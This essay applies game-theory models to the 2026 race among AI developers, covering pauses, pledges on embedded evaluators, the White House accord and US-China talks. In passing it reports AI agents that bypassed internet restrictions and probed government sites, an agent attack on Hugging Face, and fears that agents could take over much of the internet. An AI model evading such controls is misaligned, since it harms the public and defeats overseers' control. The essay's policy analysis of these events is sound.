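In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks. Its largest planned training run of that kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). After another incident in September, the company said it would stop other training and testing of its most capable models and stop running them with tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). By late November it had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, so the September pause had either ended or not affected work on those models.

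Companies can therefore stop and restart, as they can in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. *Racing to Ruin* fits these pauses badly because it assumes that stopping is permanent. The September pause also supports Fudenberg and Koh's assumption in the later paper that systems already beyond the safety threshold remain dangerous when development stops, since OpenAI restricted the use of its existing models as well as the training of new ones.

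Some decisions by states are harder to reverse. The United States tightened China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said China was ordering few of the chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own. If restrictions help create a Chinese chip industry, lifting them later will not remove it. A model in which both sides can return to their starting positions would leave out this lasting effect.

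### How many players, and what they want

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that six American companies signed the White House accord in September: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. No Chinese developer signed, and Nvidia mainly supplies chips. If Alberto is right that two companies dominate the front of the race, a two-player model may approximate it fairly well, but an agreement between those two would still leave out several capable rivals. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that states, companies and researchers are in several overlapping races.

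A company also does not always have a single goal. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Influential people at the leading companies thus wanted the option of a slowdown while their employers were competing to go faster.

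The US government was divided too. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent took a harder line, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent played down the disagreement and said officials were committed to following Trump's instructions. Treating the government as a single player is a reasonable simplification if the president settles such disputes consistently, but the model then depends heavily on one person's preferences.

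Those preferences can change quickly. The RAND model assumes that both countries have the same information and agree about the benefits and dangers, but even one person's assessment can change within a few years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By September 2026 he wanted a slowdown, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. A payoff table that described Anthropic well in 2023 would therefore have been wrong by 2026.

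### What developers' choices can reveal

A developer's choice shows only how it ranks the options it has at the time. If its rivals are racing, both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt predict that it will race too. The two games differ in how a developer responds to a rival that visibly holds back, and in 2026 that seldom happened. The "repeated game" in this table is a Prisoner's Dilemma whose players reciprocate:

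| Episode in 2026 | Games that fit | Games that fit less well |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause (February) | All four | None |
| Employees ask for ways to slow everyone (July) | Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt, repeated game | Chicken |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause after incidents (August and September) | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt, repeated game |
| Sam Altman matches Anthropic's pledge on evaluators (September) | Stag Hunt, repeated game | Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken |
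| Mark Zuckerberg sees no need for a general slowdown (September) | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt, repeated game |
| Six companies sign an accord on safety controls (September) | All four | None |
| The United States and China agree to a dialogue (September) | All four | None |

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the promise in February and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A promise to hold back whatever others do gives rivals a reason to race in Chicken and is useless or risky in the other three games, so all four games predict the change.

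The condition about a lead is more informative. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a front-runner pauses while a rival races only if it is far enough ahead, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a bigger lead results in more safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's worked example, by contrast, only a leader with a small lead slows down. The February policy fits the first two models better, though a written policy shows only what a company expects to do.

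The employees' letter describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. Under that pressure, players in a Prisoner's Dilemma would want a binding rule, and players in a Stag Hunt would want reassurance. In Chicken, a company does better to hide that it is willing to slow down. But the signatories did not set their companies' pace, so signing did not commit their employers to anything.

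### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI's pauses in August and September followed accidents with its own systems. Anthropic also stopped some external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic's own incidents, which were similar but less severe, are enough to explain its decision without reciprocity, though the timing could suggest it. Anthropic published the post on 31 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI announced its first pause.

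A pause is evidence that a company is responding to a rival only if the company would otherwise have continued. A promise to resume when competitors do would be one sign of this. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that OpenAI instead said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. A company with no competitors might have set the same condition.

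A better explanation for these pauses than Chicken is that OpenAI had more to lose than to gain from running systems it could not control. For that decision, its payoffs were closer to Harmony, where holding back is best whatever rivals do. The table lists Chicken as the best fit because it is the only one of the four games in which a developer willingly holds back while others race.

The pauses might also have shown how rivals respond to restraint. In a Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken, rivals should have kept racing, while in a Stag Hunt they should have slowed down once they trusted OpenAI to stay paused. Anthropic and Google had both released new models by late November, but companies plan and train models over months, so those releases would probably have come out whichever game they were playing. A two-week pause also gives competitors little time to change course.

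One company's accident influenced other companies most clearly through information. Amodei argued that every frontier company should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet, at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. In the RAND model, this is a rise in the perceived cost of racing, c, which can make restraint more attractive to everyone even if no company trusts another.

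Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, by contrast, implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down as a whole. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player would welcome a rule that slowed everyone. Rejecting such a rule fits Deadlock, or a game of Chicken in which Meta hopes that others will give way. Meta may also think that each developer's own caution is enough. If Meta is behind the leaders, it has a further reason to object under Roussel and colleagues' model, in which a laggard gains most by racing while others pause.

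### Pledges between companies

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps: evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic made a unilateral commitment only to the first, which lets outsiders see more of its work but does not require it to slow down. This is a sensible opening move in a Stag Hunt or a repeated game, where visibility helps others trust a company, but a company in a Prisoner's Dilemma could also keep such a commitment without giving up speed.

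Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day to give independent evaluators similar access. The companies have since gone different distances. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, whose terms Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares with Altman's pledge:

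| Evaluator | First assignment at OpenAI | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
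| Goodfire | Monitoring and correcting models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four assignments is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the main purpose of embedded evaluators in Amodei's proposal. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the agreements a retreat from Altman's promise. They may have reason to be hostile, but the published terms support their criticism. Mowshowitz also thinks the agreements fall short, though he welcomes them as a first step.

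This partial compliance fits several games. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a company would make a popular promise and then limit what it gave up to keep it. In a Stag Hunt, it might open up gradually while it watched what competitors did. OpenAI also has ordinary reasons to protect confidential information. It says the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord, which suggests that political pressure mattered too.

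Reciprocity more specifically implies that Anthropic should reduce its own evaluators' access, or threaten to, if OpenAI does not match it. That would be a strange punishment, since it would make Anthropic's own work less safe. In his November essay, Amodei instead asked for a law requiring embedded evaluators, together with limits on speed. He evidently does not expect voluntary matching to be enough.

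He still thinks that a company can influence its competitors by example. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff raises the payoff to a company that adopts the practice alone. This incentive could work well for a safety policy that applicants can see and that barely slows development. It would probably work less well for a slowdown, which would reduce the revenue that pays those recruits.

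Companies might also call for a slowdown even if they don't fear disaster. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. A market leader that wanted to keep competitors from catching up would make many of the same public statements as one that wanted time for safety research. Agreeing to limits that removed its advantage would be better evidence that the leader feared disaster.

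Some cooperation began before September. According to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing a body to test advanced models before release, prompted by a July essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. So not everything that followed Amodei's essay should be treated as a reply to it.

The White House accord has more definite dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. Meeting these deadlines would show that the companies can carry out a joint promise, but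 it would not show whether they are in a Stag Hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a company can hire an auditor and keep racing.

### The United States and China

In September, the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to discuss AI risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

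Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ notes that he did not say what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

Neither agreement, as announced, limits how fast either country develops AI. Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and his government had tightened the chip restrictions days earlier. Even states that would race in every round of a Prisoner's Dilemma could agree on a hotline, because both gain from avoiding an accidental war. Players of Chicken could also agree to one if they wanted to keep competing with less risk of a crash. The two countries seem to be playing different games over different issues, and success on one issue is weak evidence about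 the others.

According to Alberto, Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September with the words "whoever wins AI wins", and China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". Taken literally, Trump's remark describes Deadlock, since a player who cares only about winning gains nothing from mutual restraint. It could also be a bargaining position like those Fearon describes in the early Cold War. The joint guardrails announced two months later give some support to the second reading, unless they turn out to lack substance.

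### Choosing payoffs after the fact

A general objection to such models is that several games can easily explain the same event. If OpenAI pauses, a modeller can say that it feared an accident more than it wanted to win, and if it resumes, that the fear has faded. A developer can rank four different payoffs in 24 possible orders, and seeing it race against a racing rival rules out only half of them. If it also races against a rival that holds back, six orders remain, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a treaty is worthwhile, and Deadlock, in which a treaty is pointless.

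Repeated games are even more flexible. Under the folk theorem, patient players can sustain either permanent restraint or permanent racing, so neither outcome would refute a repeated model.

Abraham and colleagues describe their model as a neutral way for policymakers to compare strategies, and acknowledge that it does not capture the full complexity of the race. The model is meant to separate dangers that come from the technology from those that come from incentives, which cooperation could change. Because they calculate the payoffs from a few quantities, someone who disagrees with the result has to say which quantity is wrong. This is better than arguing about whether the race "is" a Prisoner's Dilemma.

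Predictions about changes are another defence. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, pacing is easier to sustain when rivals find out about a sprint sooner. A modeller could write down that prediction before evaluators arrive at a company and check it afterwards. The events of 2026 are a poor test because, after the attack on Hugging Face, companies had more reason to fear accidents, governments took more interest, and evaluators gained access, all at about the same time. If development slows in 2027, any of these changes could be the cause.

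### Whether talk of a race helps to cause one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh object that describing AI development as a race can be dangerous even if nobody is seriously racing. The description may encourage developers to cut corners on safety, make it harder for rivals to talk, and persuade governments to start the race they fear.

The models help to show when talk of a race could start one. In the RAND example with a racing cost of 3, a country should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back too. If talk of a race lowers its confidence from 70 to 60 per cent, it should race, and its rival then has good reason to race too. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the same talk makes no difference, because racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Rhetoric can also do harm by making rivals more hostile,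 even if it doesn't change their expectations, because greater enmity reduces safety in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

A call for restraint can sound competitive. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argued that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and he supported restrictions on chip exports. China's *Global Times* described his proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. But Beijing would have objected to the export restrictions however he presented them, so its reaction does not show how much his wording mattered.

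Modellers can reply that the incentives would exist even if nobody described them, and that countries that understand a dilemma are better placed to escape it. Abraham and colleagues expect incentives to favour acceleration until countries have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the global risks. Their paper's title mentions only a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the same model gives a Stag Hunt when racing is harmful enough. A reader who remembers only the title could conclude that restraint is hopeless.

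Public statements can also make restraint more likely. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* partly to help establish common knowledge that developers may need to coordinate. In a Stag Hunt, that knowledge could give a company the confidence to hold back. The letter is better evidence of what employees want than of what their companies will do, so a competitor would be wise to wait for a company's management to say the same before holding back.
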